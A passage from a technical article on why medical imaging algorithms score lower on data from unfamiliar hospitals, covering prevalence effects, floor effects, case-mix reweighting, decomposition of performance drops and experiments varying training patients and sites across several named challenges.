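All three teams had a higher mean average precision on the external images, but two had a lower AUC there. The two metrics can move in opposite directions on the same predictions because average precision, unlike AUC, depends on prevalence.

### Which metrics move with prevalence

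As the RARE25 example showed, precision falls as a disease becomes rarer. Sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity don't change, because the first describes only sick patients and the second only healthy ones. Precision combines them with the prevalence:

precision = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For an algorithm with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, the metrics are:

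| Metric | At 50% prevalence | At 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| F1 score | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average precision of a random ranking | about 0.50 | about 0.05 |

Accuracy stays the same here only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, accuracy would rise from 0.83 to 0.94 as the disease became rarer, because more of the patients would be free of the disease, and the algorithm classifies those patients more accurately.

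Changes in class balance can also make probability estimates less accurate. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), researchers studied 30 medical image classification tasks. They calibrated algorithms on one set of images, then tested them on sets with increasingly imbalanced classes, up to ten to one. Errors in the estimated probabilities generally grew with the imbalance. An alarm threshold that suits one hospital may therefore be wrong for another, as probably happened with the sepsis algorithms.

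Organisers can remove the direct effect on precision by scoring both cohorts at the same prevalence. RARE25's hidden test set had about seven normal images for every image with early cancer. To score the algorithms at 100 to one, Jaspers and colleagues kept all 23,176 normal images, drew about 232 of the 3,232 cancer images at random, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. If an algorithm's sensitivity and specificity are known, organisers can use the formula above to make the same adjustment without resampling.

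#### What this means for the X-rays

The mix of the six findings differed greatly between PadChest and NIH. The next table shows how a hypothetical detector would score if its sensitivity and specificity were 0.80 for every finding at both hospitals.

| Finding | Share of PadChest images | Share of NIH images | Precision, PadChest | Precision, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 80.3% | 35.4% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
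| Goitre | 8.2% | 13.9% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Bulla (an air pocket in the lung) | 4.9% | 26.6% | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Osteopenia (thin bones) | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Adenopathy (swollen lymph nodes) | 3.3% | 19.0% | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Infarction (tissue killed by a blocked vessel) | 0% | 3.8% | – | 0.14 |
| Mean | | | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The detector is equally good at both hospitals, yet its mean precision is 0.06 higher at NIH. Every finding counts equally in the mean, so the gains for bulla and adenopathy outweigh the loss for scoliosis. Average precision responds to prevalence similarly to precision at one threshold, so it was likely to rise somewhat at NIH even if the algorithms hadn't improved. A random ranking would score roughly 0.2 on either set, so team G was barely better than guessing at both hospitals.

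AUC avoids this problem, but the mean AUC for NIH depends heavily on one image, the only one there that showed osteopenia. That finding counts for a sixth of the mean. If an algorithm moved this image from the top of its ranking to the bottom, its mean AUC would fall by 0.17, more than twice the largest difference between the hospitals. The PadChest mean can't include infarction, because no image there showed it.

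The organisers had also selected the external images. They used radiology reports to find 159 candidates, and two radiologists looked for the six findings in each. Both confirmed a finding in 30 images. They disagreed about another 53, and a third radiologist accepted 49 of those. The organisers kept these 79 images and left out the rest. Dong and colleagues suggest that this selection may have favoured clear, typical examples. That is possible, but the first two radiologists had disagreed about 49 of the 79 (62%), so the set can't consist only of obvious cases.

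Another possible explanation is that all three teams used models pretrained on American chest X-rays, which the NIH images may have resembled more than the Spanish images did. Dong and colleagues also list differences in image resolution, X-ray beam direction and labelling method, and they call the comparison exploratory. The results give no good reason to think the algorithms transferred without loss.

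### A small drop from a score near chance

The Universal UltraSound Image Challenge 2025 (UUSIC25) had the opposite result. *Diagnostic Performance of Universal-Learning Ultrasound AI Across Multiple Organs and Tasks* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the challenge's 15 algorithms, each of which had to outline organs and diagnose diseases in ultrasound images of seven parts of the body. The training data combined public images with 30% of the images from two Chinese hospitals. The organisers tested the algorithms on half of the remaining Chinese images and on 512 images from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, which had supplied no training data.

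Lin and colleagues compare the Chinese and Dutch results for one task, sorting breast cancers into four molecular subtypes. The table covers the five algorithms that ranked highest overall. Its last column shows the drop in AUC as a fraction of the internal AUC's margin above 0.5, the chance level.

| Algorithm | Internal AUC | Dutch AUC | Drop | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
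| SMART (winner) | 0.571 | 0.508 | 0.063 | 89% |
| AImageLab-zip | 0.544 | 0.503 | 0.041 | 93% |
| Lanzhou | 0.612 | 0.474 | 0.138 | More than 100% |
| FDBMELAB | 0.580 | 0.513 | 0.067 | 84% |
| SDFMU | 0.584 | 0.567 | 0.017 | 20% |

Lin and colleagues describe the winner as more stable than Lanzhou because its drop was less than half as large. But the winner scored only 0.071 above chance before the drop, and it lost nearly all of that margin. An algorithm that fell from 0.950 to 0.887 would have the same drop of 0.063 but still rank patients well. This is a floor effect, in which a score has less room to fall the closer it is to chance, so an algorithm that guessed at both hospitals would have no drop and look perfectly robust.

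Lanzhou's Dutch score of 0.474 is consistent with guessing, because its 95% interval (0.439 to 0.506) includes chance level. Lanzhou also had the highest internal score, and the highest of several uncertain scores is likely to be an overestimate, so its large drop may be partly due to luck. Of the five algorithms, only SDFMU had a Dutch interval entirely above chance (0.533 to 0.602). Lin and colleagues suggest that its architecture may have learnt features that vary less between hospitals, though one algorithm is little evidence for that.

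The percentages in the table are good for spotting a floor effect but too unstable for ranking algorithms. The 95% interval for the winner's internal AUC runs from 0.505 to 0.643, so the winner might have had as little as 0.005 or as much as 0.143 to lose before reaching chance (0.5). Organisers could instead decide in advance how far above chance the reference score must be for them to interpret a drop.

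Other tasks in the challenge would have been far more informative. The winner's AUC for distinguishing benign from malignant breast tumours was about 0.84, which leaves room for a drop. Lin and colleagues report the Dutch scores separately for only one task, in which four of the five leading algorithms performed close to chance. They nevertheless say that the algorithms showed "robust generalization" on a test set that included the Dutch images.

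### Glaucoma algorithms that did better abroad

In an older challenge, AIROGS, neither prevalence nor a floor effect explains the external scores. de Vente, Vermeer and colleagues (2023), in *AIROGS*, report how 14 teams trained algorithms to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. The 101,442 training photographs came from screening centres across the United States, and the internal test set had 11,290 photographs of other patients. The teams submitted containers, so the organisers could later run the same algorithms on three public datasets from abroad:

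- REFUGE, from China, with 40 photographs of glaucoma and 360 without it;
- GAMMA, also from China, with 50 of each;
- DRIMDB, from Turkey, with 216 images that tested only whether algorithms could recognise unusable photographs.

De Vente and colleagues report that many algorithms did at least as well on all three external datasets as on the internal test. One of the main measures was sensitivity at 95% specificity. The best algorithm reached 0.85 on the internal test, about the same as human graders, while the best results were 0.88 on REFUGE and 1.00 on GAMMA. All but one of the algorithms had a higher sensitivity on REFUGE than on the internal test, and all of them did on GAMMA.

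Prevalence cannot account for this, because sensitivity at a fixed specificity doesn't depend on it. The foreign photographs may have been easier, which could hide a transfer loss. For GAMMA, the organisers counted only intermediate and advanced glaucoma as positive, and advanced disease is usually easier to see. They had also filled the internal test with a broad range of photographs from routine screening, which they describe as challenging.

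There is some evidence against a large transfer loss on REFUGE. Algorithms from REFUGE's own challenge, which were trained on REFUGE images, had a mean AUC of 0.94 on the REFUGE test set, compared with 0.95 for the AIROGS algorithms. This resembles a comparison between training on the same dataset (B→B) and training on a different one (A→B). However, the teams were different and the AIROGS training set was at least 50 times larger, which could have made up for some transfer loss.

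The perfect score on GAMMA has the opposite problem to UUSIC25's. An algorithm that reaches 1.00 can't score any higher, so the test can't distinguish it from a better one. The test is also small. Finding all 50 cases is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 0.93, and with 50 healthy eyes, an algorithm can raise at most two false alarms if its specificity is to be at least 95%.

### Reweighting to a common case mix

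If organisers have recorded what makes some cases harder, they can calculate how much of a drop comes from having more of them. Suppose they divide patients into easy and hard cases by the size of the lesion (all figures are invented):

| Cohort | Accuracy, easy cases | Accuracy, hard cases | Easy : hard | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.95 | 0.75 | 80 : 20 | 0.910 |
| Unseen | 0.93 | 0.70 | 40 : 60 | 0.792 |

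The drop is 0.118. To reweight the seen cohort, keep its accuracy within each group but use the unseen cohort's mix:

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.830

The drop then splits into

(0.910 − 0.830) + (0.830 − 0.792) = 0.080 + 0.038

Case mix accounts for 0.080 of the drop, and lower accuracy within the groups accounts for the other 0.038. As with smoke in the surgical video, the split depends on which cohort's mix is used for weighting. Reweighting the unseen cohort to the seen cohort's mix would attribute 0.092 to case mix and 0.026 to lower accuracy within the groups.

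The 0.038 isn't purely transfer loss, because the groups are crude. The unseen hospital's small lesions, for example, may also be fainter. Organisers must also define the groups by something other than the algorithms' results, because if "hard" means "the algorithms got it wrong", case mix will appear to explain almost any drop.

In practice, an analyst gives each patient in the seen cohort a weight, which is the group's share of the unseen cohort divided by its share of the seen one. Easy cases get 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5 and hard cases get 0.60 / 0.20 = 3. Because a few patients now count for a lot, the reweighted score is less certain. A common guide is the effective sample size:

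effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

With 100 seen patients, the effective sample size is 100² / (80 × 0.5² + 20 × 3²) = 50, so the reweighted score is about as precise as one from 50 unweighted patients. If only two of the 100 seen patients were hard cases, each would need a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would be between five and six.

Splitting patients by age, scanner, severity and lesion size can produce dozens of groups, many of them empty. A mixed model can adjust for several factors at once. Another option is to weight patients using their estimated probability of belonging to one cohort or the other. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, propose such weights to separate the effect of poor generalisability on measures such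 as AUC from the effect of differences between patients.

### Measuring how different the patients are

Before dividing up a drop, it helps to know whether the unseen cohort was much of a test. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, distinguish reproducibility, which means that a model works on new patients like the old ones, from transportability, which means that it works on different but related patients. An unfamiliar hospital with very similar patients tests mainly reproducibility. Their framework has three steps:

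1. **Compare the patients.** Fit a "membership model", a regression that tries to predict which cohort each patient came from, using at least the original model's inputs and the patient's outcome. If its AUC is near 0.5, the cohorts are alike. Also compare the average and spread of the risks that the original model predicts in each cohort.
2. **Measure performance.** Check how well the model ranks patients and whether its predicted risks match the observed ones.
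3. **Interpret the two together.** Decide whether the result reflects reproducibility or transportability, and whether the model needs adjusting for the new setting.

Debray and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts blood clots in the leg from eight pieces of information, such as recent surgery and a blood test. They built it on data from 1,295 primary care patients and tested it on three other groups.

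| Patients | AUC of the membership model | AUC for blood clots |
|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care (1,295) | – | 0.79 |
| Validation 1, primary care (791) | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Validation 2, primary care (1,028) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Validation 3, hospital care (1,756) | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The only group with a lower AUC was the one most like the development patients. In the two less similar groups, the AUC rose. This is less strange than it looks, because the predicted risks were more spread out there. If every patient has a risk between 18% and 22%, no model can rank them well. If half have a risk of 2% and half 60%, ranking them is easy. (The development score of 0.79 comes from the patients used to build the model and is probably a little too high, which would account for part of the apparent loss in the first group.)

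Risk estimates can also get worse when AUC rises. The model had its best AUC in the hospital patients, but its predicted risks were too low. By the published correction, a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of about 32%. Debray and colleagues recommend adjusting the model before using it in hospital patients.

The framework helps interpret a performance drop but doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. It needs patient-level data from the development cohort, or at least good summaries of that data, and it cannot detect unrecorded differences. A membership model with too many inputs can also overfit and exaggerate the difference between cohorts. Researchers still use the framework. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders*, for example, included gender, the outcomes and every predictor in its membership model.

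Image challenges have to choose the inputs to a membership model carefully. All the NIH X-rays measured 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while the PadChest images varied in size and were much larger on average. The model could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly from image size alone, without revealing anything about the patients. Age, severity and lesion size would be more useful inputs.

### Splitting the drop in three

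In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) quantify how much each cause contributes to a performance drop. They compare the cohorts on a "shared distribution", which gives most weight to the kinds of patient common in both. If a kind of patient makes up a share p of the seen cohort and q of the unseen one, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to pq / (p + q).

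In the earlier example, this is 0.80 × 0.40 / 1.20 = 0.267 for easy cases and 0.20 × 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.150 for hard ones, or 64% and 36% after rescaling. With that mix, accuracy is 0.878 in the seen cohort and 0.847 in the unseen one. The drop of 0.118 now has three parts:

| Change | Calculation | Part of the drop | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the seen cohort's mix to the shared mix | 0.910 − 0.878 | 0.032 | Give hard cases more weight in training |
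| From seen to unseen patients, both with the shared mix | 0.878 − 0.847 | 0.031 | Look for missing information or different labels, or collect new labelled data |
| From the shared mix to the unseen cohort's mix | 0.847 − 0.792 | 0.055 | Collect more of the cases that are rare in the seen cohort |

When there are many factors, an analyst trains a classifier, much like Debray's membership model, to tell the cohorts apart. If the cohorts are the same size, each seen patient is weighted by the estimated probability of coming from the unseen cohort, and each unseen patient by the estimated probability of coming from the seen cohort. Patients whom the classifier confidently assigns to the correct cohort therefore get little weight.

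Cai and colleagues tested the method on American census data, using shifts they had created themselves. In one test, they withheld people's education from an algorithm that predicted whether people had jobs. The algorithm was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to the middle part. This was correct, because people with the same recorded traits had different chances of employment in the two states. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When the researchers instead trained an algorithm only on people aged 25 or under, the method assigned almost all of a 17-point drop to people unlike those in the training data.

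These results are encouraging, but how the drop divides into parts depends on how the analyst describes each case. In a test on satellite images, Cai and colleagues described each image by the features that a neural network had extracted from it. The total drop was about 7 points for both networks they compared, but the middle part was practically zero for an ordinary network and 5.3 points for one trained to make old and new images look alike. Changing the features moved the loss from one part to another without removing much of it.

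The method also works only for scores that are averages over individual cases, such as accuracy or the per-image Dice score. Cai and colleagues exclude the F1 score, and AUC doesn't fit either because it compares pairs of patients. The method handles two cohorts at a time.

#### When the cohorts barely overlap

Both reweighting and the three-part split need the same kinds of patient in both cohorts. If the seen hospital has only FDG scans and the unseen one has only PSMA scans, reweighting can't make one set resemble the other. The shared distribution is then empty, so the three-part split isn't valid.

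Slight overlap is more likely to mislead, because the software still produces an answer. Suppose 98 of 100 seen patients are easy cases and 98 of 100 unseen patients are hard. The shared mix is half easy and half hard, so half of each cohort's score depends on just two patients, and each cohort's effective sample size is about eight. The middle part of the drop may be badly wrong, and it describes a mix of patients that neither hospital has.

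The last part of the drop is also hard to interpret here. If the unseen hospital labels hard cases differently and the seen hospital has almost no hard cases, much of the resulting loss will be attributed to case mix. Organisers should therefore publish the effective sample size and the distribution of the weights with any decomposition. They could also limit the comparison to types of patient found in both cohorts and report the others separately, without assigning a cause.

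### From groups of causes to single variables

Even a reliable split into two or three parts leaves a developer with much to investigate. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to individual variables, with confidence intervals. The method estimates how well a change in each variable explains the differences in performance between groups of patients. This is more useful than listing the variables that changed most, because an algorithm may barely use a variable that changed a lot. If certain diagnoses explain much of the difference, the developer can check whether patients really had them more often or whether staff just recorded them differently. Retraining may help in the first case, while the second may call for better record-keeping.

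*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives an example from two hospitals, where an algorithm predicted which patients would be readmitted. Accuracy fell by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the patients at the new hospital. The method pointed to the number of emergency department visits, and the researchers found that this variable had been extracted differently for the two hospitals. After they corrected it, differences in the patients' recorded characteristics no longer produced a significant drop in any subgroup. Reweighting on the uncorrected variable would have treated a data error as a difference in case mix.

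## Separating small training sets from unfamiliar data

Reweighting and the three-part split both start from a trained algorithm, so they can't show how it would have done with more training data. This matters because public medical training sets are often small. If an algorithm trained on 200 patients from one hospital does badly at another, it may have seen too few patients of any kind, or none like the new ones. More patients from the original hospital would help in the first case but would help little in the second, where the developers need patients from elsewhere.

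The size of the training set can affect the drop, so a reference test set alone doesn't show whether the cause is too little training data or unfamiliar data. Suppose metal implants leave streaks on 2% of scans at the home hospital and on 20% at the new one. With 200 training patients, the algorithm has seen about four such scans, and failing on them barely lowers its score at home but lowers it more at the new hospital. With 5,000 it has seen about 100, which may be enough to learn from. The drop would then shrink even though all the training patients still came from the home hospital. But if the new hospital's scanner produces a kind of image that never occurs at home, adding more home patients wouldn't provide any examples of it.

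### Varying patients and sites separately

Organisers can separate the effect of a small training set from that of unfamiliar data by training the same method on different numbers of patients and sites, then scoring every version on the same seen and unseen cohorts. Each cell below gives the seen score, the unseen score and the drop, and all the numbers are invented.

| Training patients in total | From 1 site | From 4 sites | From 16 sites |
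|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 | 0.69 − 0.61 = 0.08 | 0.67 − 0.63 = 0.04 |
| 640 | 0.78 − 0.62 = 0.16 | 0.77 − 0.70 = 0.07 | 0.76 − 0.73 = 0.03 |
| 2,560 | 0.82 − 0.65 = 0.17 | 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06 | 0.81 − 0.79 = 0.02 |

Each step down a column adds patients at each site. In the first column, this raises both scores but doesn't shrink the drop. Each step across a row adds sites while keeping the total number of patients the same, and the drop shrinks a lot. In this example, the small training set lowers scores everywhere and unfamiliar data cause the drop. If the drop in the first column had fallen from 0.15 to 0.05, a general lack of data would have been the better explanation.

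When the training set grows by adding whole hospitals, from 160 patients at one site to 640 at four and 2,560 at 16, the performance drop falls from 0.15 to 0.02. But the numbers of patients and sites increase together, so their effects are confounded.

One of the two experiments in *Fighting the scanner effect in brain MRI segmentation* (2022) changed the
variety and the amount of training data together. The researchers took 15 scans from each dataset and raised the number of datasets from one to 70, which also raised the total number of training scans from 15 to 1,049. The gap between internal and external scores gradually disappeared. The internal test set also changed at each step, because its scans came from whichever datasets were used for training. In the other experiment, the researchers kept all 70 datasets and used between one and 15 scans from each. Both internal and external scores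 improved as the number of scans rose. Together, the two experiments allow a nearly fair comparison of variety, between 70 scans from 70 datasets and 60 scans from four.

*Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025) compares two versions of a method for mapping bundles of nerve fibres, both trained on 20 people, who came from either one site or six. Using six sites raised the Dice score from 62.0% to 63.7% on test subjects from the first site, and from 63.1% to 64.9% on those from the other five. The gains were almost identical, so variety helped slightly everywhere, with no particular benefit at the unfamiliar sites. The one-site version also showed no performance drop at those sites, where it scored slightly higher than at its own.

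Image augmentation can sometimes supply the variety that extra centres would add to training data. *Domain generalization in deep learning for contrast-enhanced imaging* (2021) found that training heart MRI algorithms on several centres improved their performance at new centres, but only without augmentation. An experiment that varies patients and sites should therefore use the same augmentation throughout, and its result may hold only for methods that use a similar amount.

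Each cell also needs several random draws of training patients, because small training sets give erratic results. *3D Regression Neural Network for the Quantification of Enlarged Perivascular Spaces* (2018) used five draws at each size to test a network that rates fluid-filled spaces around the brain's blood vessels. The network's agreement with human ratings (1 would be perfect) averaged 0.30 with 40 training scans, 0.66 with 200 and 0.74 with 1,000, then levelled off. Results varied more between draws with 40 scans than with larger sets. A drop measured at 40 scans could therefore reflect which scans the researchers drew more than the move to a new hospital.

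### One small training set and two sources

*Rapid Artificial Intelligence Solutions in a Pandemic* (Roth, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes COVID-19-20, a challenge from the first year of the pandemic in which algorithms outlined lung damage from COVID-19 in CT scans. Teams received 199 training and 50 validation scans from a public Chinese dataset. The test set had 23 more scans from that dataset and 23 from an American one. Of the 98 teams that finished, the ten highest ranked all did worse on the American scans. The table shows the top two teams and those with the smallest and largest drops among the ten.

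| Final rank | Mean Dice, Chinese scans | Mean Dice, American scans | Drop in mean | Drop in median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.598 | 0.136 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.569 | 0.171 | 0.068 |
| 8 | 0.723 | 0.593 | 0.130 | 0.106 |
| 9 | 0.722 | 0.545 | 0.177 | 0.064 |

Across all ten, the mean fell by about 0.15 and the median by about 0.08, so much of the drop came from a minority of American scans on which the algorithms failed badly. On one of these scans, both leading algorithms marked a normal blood vessel as a lesion and missed the real one.

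With 23 patients in each group, the size of the drop is very uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the winner's drop runs from almost zero to 0.27. The agreement among the ten teams adds little certainty, because they all processed data from the same patients.

Roth and colleagues think that differences in image resolution, scanners and imaging protocols were probably the main causes. Lesion volumes were similar in the two datasets, so lesion size is an unlikely explanation, though disease stage may have differed. They also suggest that limited training data hurt the algorithms' performance. The challenge can't show how much each of these factors mattered, because every team had the same 199 labelled scans from one source. More scans from that source might not have been enough, since autoPET II's algorithms had 1,014 from one hospital and still did worse at another.

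The labels may have exaggerated the drop. Radiologists made them by correcting an existing algorithm's drafts, which carried the same risk of bias as in the FeTS challenge. The bias may have been stronger for the Chinese scans, because the project that produced that algorithm had already annotated 245 of the 272.

The winning team had one of the smaller drops, perhaps because it added unlabelled scans from the public archive that hosted both datasets. It trained a first network on the labelled scans, used it to outline the lesions in the unlabelled ones, and trained a second network on all the scans. But the fifth-placed team tried something similar, noticed that its extra scans partly overlapped the final test data, and submitted a version without them. If the winner's extra scans overlapped too, the American source wasn't fully unseen for that team.

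### Retraining submitted code on more patients

An ordinary container holds an algorithm that is already trained, so organisers who want to change the training set need the code that trained it. *The STOIC2021 COVID-19 AI challenge* (Boulogne, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) describes a challenge that asked teams for this code. Their algorithms had to predict from a CT scan whether a patient with COVID-19 would be intubated or die within a month.

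In the qualification phase, teams trained on 2,000 public scans and submitted containers as usual. The best teams then submitted their training code, and the organisers ran it on 9,724 scans, most of which the teams never saw. Only three of the eight programs finished on the first attempt. The organisers checked the error messages for private information before passing them to the teams, and ran a practice round where teams could see everything, using the public scans. Three more programs then worked.

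All six teams did better with the larger training set than in the qualification phase, and the winner reached an AUC of 0.815. The extra patients may not explain all of the improvement, because at least four of the teams had also changed their methods between the phases, for example by adding a second type of network or by training the severity model only on patients who had tested positive. The team simon.j reported no changes, so its improvement is the clearest evidence that more patients helped.

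None of this concerns a performance drop, because the organisers drew all the training and test sets at random from one database, so every test set was a reference test set rather than an external one. Boulogne and colleagues explain that they didn't use external data because no public dataset recorded the same outcome. But their own data came from a study with many centres, so they could have held back whole hospitals and measured the drop after training on 2,000 patients and again after training on more.

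Submitted training code could also supply the B→B scores that most of these challenges lack. Without releasing any private records, organisers who hold both cohorts could train each team's algorithm once on A and once on the same number of patients from B, then test both versions on other patients from B.

The main obstacle is computing time. STOIC2021 allowed each program up to 120 hours on two graphics processors. Running six programs for every cell of a three-by-three table like the one above could take 6,480 hours, or 270 days, on one such pair, and five random draws per cell would take five times as long. Smaller training sets need less time and organisers can use several machines, but most would still have to run fewer cells. The four corners would be a sensible choice because they show the effect of patients, the effect of sites and whether one effect depends on the other.

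### The same number of patients from another country

FOMO25, a 2025 brain MRI challenge, comes close to matching the size of the training sets. It tested foundation models, which first learn from many unlabelled images and then adapt to a task using a few labelled ones (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*). In the main track, the unlabelled data were 60,529 scans of 11,187 people from 16 public sources. The labelled cases came from India or Boston, and all the test patients came from hospitals in Denmark.

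For comparison, the organisers trained ordinary networks without the unlabelled scans, once on the same foreign cases as the teams and once on Danish validation cases. These networks' scores can be calculated from the published differences.

| Task | Foreign training cases | Danish training cases | Ordinary network, foreign cases | Ordinary network, Danish cases | Best foundation model, foreign cases |
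|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an infarct (AUC) | 21 (India) | 80 | 0.579 | 0.684 | 0.789 |
| Outlining a meningioma (Dice) | 23 (India) | 25 | 0.089 | 0.244 | 0.261 |
| Estimating age (average error in years, lower is better) | 200 (Boston) | 200 | 16.79 | 13.05 | 10.96 |

For meningiomas and age, the two ordinary networks had almost the same number of training cases, so their differences of 0.155 in Dice score and 3.74 years are mainly due to where the cases came from. For infarcts, the Danish-trained network had nearly four times as many cases, so its advantage of 0.105 combines the effects of more training data and more familiar data.

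The meningioma task shows both problems. A network trained on familiar patients still scored only 0.244, so 25 cases were far too few for it. When it was trained on Indian patients instead, it lost most of that score. The annotations are an unlikely cause because both countries used the same labelling protocol, but Munk and colleagues say the tumours may have differed in size and location.

Of the 19 foundation models that teams submitted, 16 ranked above the ordinary network trained on the same foreign cases, and the best one for each task beat the network trained on Danish cases. However, the table shows the best of ten teams for each task separately, selected after the test. The team with the best infarct score had a Dice score of 0.003 for meningiomas. Only one model, FOMO2JOMO, ranked significantly above the Danish-trained networks across all three tasks. Teams could also test their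 algorithms on the Danish validation cases as often as they liked, so the Danish data weren't entirely unfamiliar to them.

More labelled data from elsewhere may help too. In a second track that allowed any data for pretraining, FOMO2JOMO's average error for age was 6.80 years, about half that of the Danish-trained network. Munk and colleagues cite this entry as a sign that supervised training works well with many labels.

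FOMO25 had no test patients from India or Boston, so it measured a transfer loss but not a drop. It also used only one training set size for each task. Repeating the meningioma comparison with 100 and 400 cases from each country would show whether the difference between the countries shrinks as the training set grows.

### Fixing the number of labelled examples

UNICORN, another challenge from 2025, gives every team the same small number of labelled examples and also controls how they use them. Stegeman, Philipp and colleagues (2026), in *Designing UNICORN*, describe its 20 tasks, which cover radiology, pathology and medical reports. Most tasks have 48 labelled examples. For the 11 tasks that use only images, the evaluation has two steps:

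1. The team's container converts each image into a set of numerical features. It doesn't receive the labels or learn which images are examples and which are test cases, and the foundation model inside it stays fixed.
2. The organisers' own container trains a small network, called an adaptor, on the features and labels of the examples. The adaptor starts from scratch and then predicts the answers for the test cases.

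A team therefore can't win an image task by collecting more labels for the final step or by tuning it more carefully. The text tasks are less restrictive, because the team's model receives the labelled examples and the test reports together and may adapt to them in any way.

The organisers rescale each score to 0 for a trivial method and 1 for a perfect one so that they can average different metrics. For instance, an AUC of 0.67 becomes about 0.33. They tested the system with a baseline that combines several existing models.

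| Type of task | Number of tasks | Baseline's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 8 | 0.63 |
| Pathology images | 6 | 0.34 |
| Radiology images | 5 | 0.08 |
| Describing a pathology image in words | 1 | 0.14 |
| All | 20 | 0.38 |

The baseline scored 0.77 for grading prostate biopsies but 0.00 for finding mitoses and for finding lung nodules. The adaptor, the foundation model and the nature of the task all vary together, as Stegeman and colleagues point out, so these scores don't show that 48 examples are enough for grading and too few for detection. The small adaptors may suit grading much better than tasks where an algorithm has to locate something, and fewer good foundation models existed for 3D radiology scans than for pathology.

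Fixing the number of examples makes model comparisons fairer, but it can't show how that number affects performance. UNICORN also doesn't measure a performance drop. Its data come from 17 institutions, but most of the test data come from a single academic centre. One of the organisers writes in *Lessons learned from organizing UNICORN* that robustness to new data should have been among the design principles, and that its absence affects how people should interpret the results.

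The two-step system would nevertheless let the organisers run part of the experiment on patients and sites with little computation. Once a container has converted the images, they can retrain the adaptor as often as they like without running the foundation model again. They could use 12, 24 or 48 examples from one hospital, then the same numbers from several, and test each adaptor on seen and unseen hospitals. This would vary only the labelled examples. The foundation model might already have been trained on the "unseen" hospital's images, so teams would have to disclose their pretraining data.

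### More patients or a new kind of scan

*CrossPan* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did vary the amount of data. It is a benchmark for outlining the pancreas in 1,386 MRI scans from eight centres. The scans use three sequences, which are ways of running the scanner that give tissues different brightness. T1-weighted and T2-weighted scans are the most common, and tissue that is dark on one can be bright on the other. The third sequence, out-of-phase, suppresses the signal from fat.

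In one experiment, the researchers trained algorithms on T1-weighted scans from two American centres and tested them on the same type of scan from other centres. The differences in Dice score between centres shrank as the researchers added training scans. The number of training centres stayed at two, so this corresponds to going down a column of the table of patients and sites. At least part of the gap between centres therefore came from having too little training data overall.

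Peng and colleagues then varied the number of test scans and found that the measured gap fluctuated less with more scans. They suggest that part of the gap reported in earlier studies may come from small samples instead of real differences between centres. This is plausible for individual studies. If patients' Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the averages of two groups of five patients will typically differ by about 0.05 by chance alone, and those of two groups of 20 by about 0.025. But chance would raise scores at the new centre as often as it lowered them, so it can't explain why 81% of the algorithms in the review by Yu and colleagues did worse on outside data, unless researchers were more likely to publish drops than gains.

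Changing the MRI sequence had a far larger effect. None of the seven ordinary networks scored above 0.02 when trained on T1-weighted scans and tested on T2-weighted ones. The figures below are for nnU-Net.

| Trained on | Tested on | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted | T1-weighted | 0.835 |
| T2-weighted | T2-weighted | 0.863 |
| T1-weighted | T2-weighted | 0.0003 |
| T1-weighted and out-of-phase | T2-weighted | 0.161 |
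| All three | All three | 0.818 |

A network trained on T2-weighted scans does slightly better than its T1-weighted counterpart, so the whole drop is a transfer loss and not a sign that T2-weighted scans are harder. Unfamiliar centres can't explain the drop either, because the training and test scans came largely from the same centres. On 60 scans from an outside dataset, AMOS, the network trained on T1-weighted scans scored 0.816, only 0.019 below its score on its original test data. The researchers infer that most AMOS scans resemble T1-weighted ones.

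Longer training did not solve the problem of transfer between sequences. Increasing training from 100 to 1,000 passes through the T1-weighted scans kept improving results on T1-weighted scans from other centres, but results on out-of-phase scans levelled off or got worse. Peng and colleagues did not test whether adding thousands of T1-weighted patients would help with T2-weighted scans. It seems unlikely, because the added scans would all show the same relationship between tissue and brightness.

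Adding out-of-phase scans to the training set raised one network's score from practically zero to 0.161 and SegResNet's from 0.013 to 0.306. The benchmark has only 186 such scans, so variety probably mattered more than quantity. To confirm this, the researchers could replace some of the T1-weighted training scans with out-of-phase ones, keeping the total the same.

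## Planning a challenge that can explain a drop

Organisers have tested algorithms on unseen cohorts in very different ways, and some designs explained performance drops much better than others.

| Challenge | What changed between training and test | Reference test set | Unseen cohorts or groups | Recorded factors | Cause the design could isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TADPOLE algorithms, retested in 2025 | Country, recruitment, follow-up | Yes | 3 | Age, diagnosis, visits, missing scans | Missing measurements |
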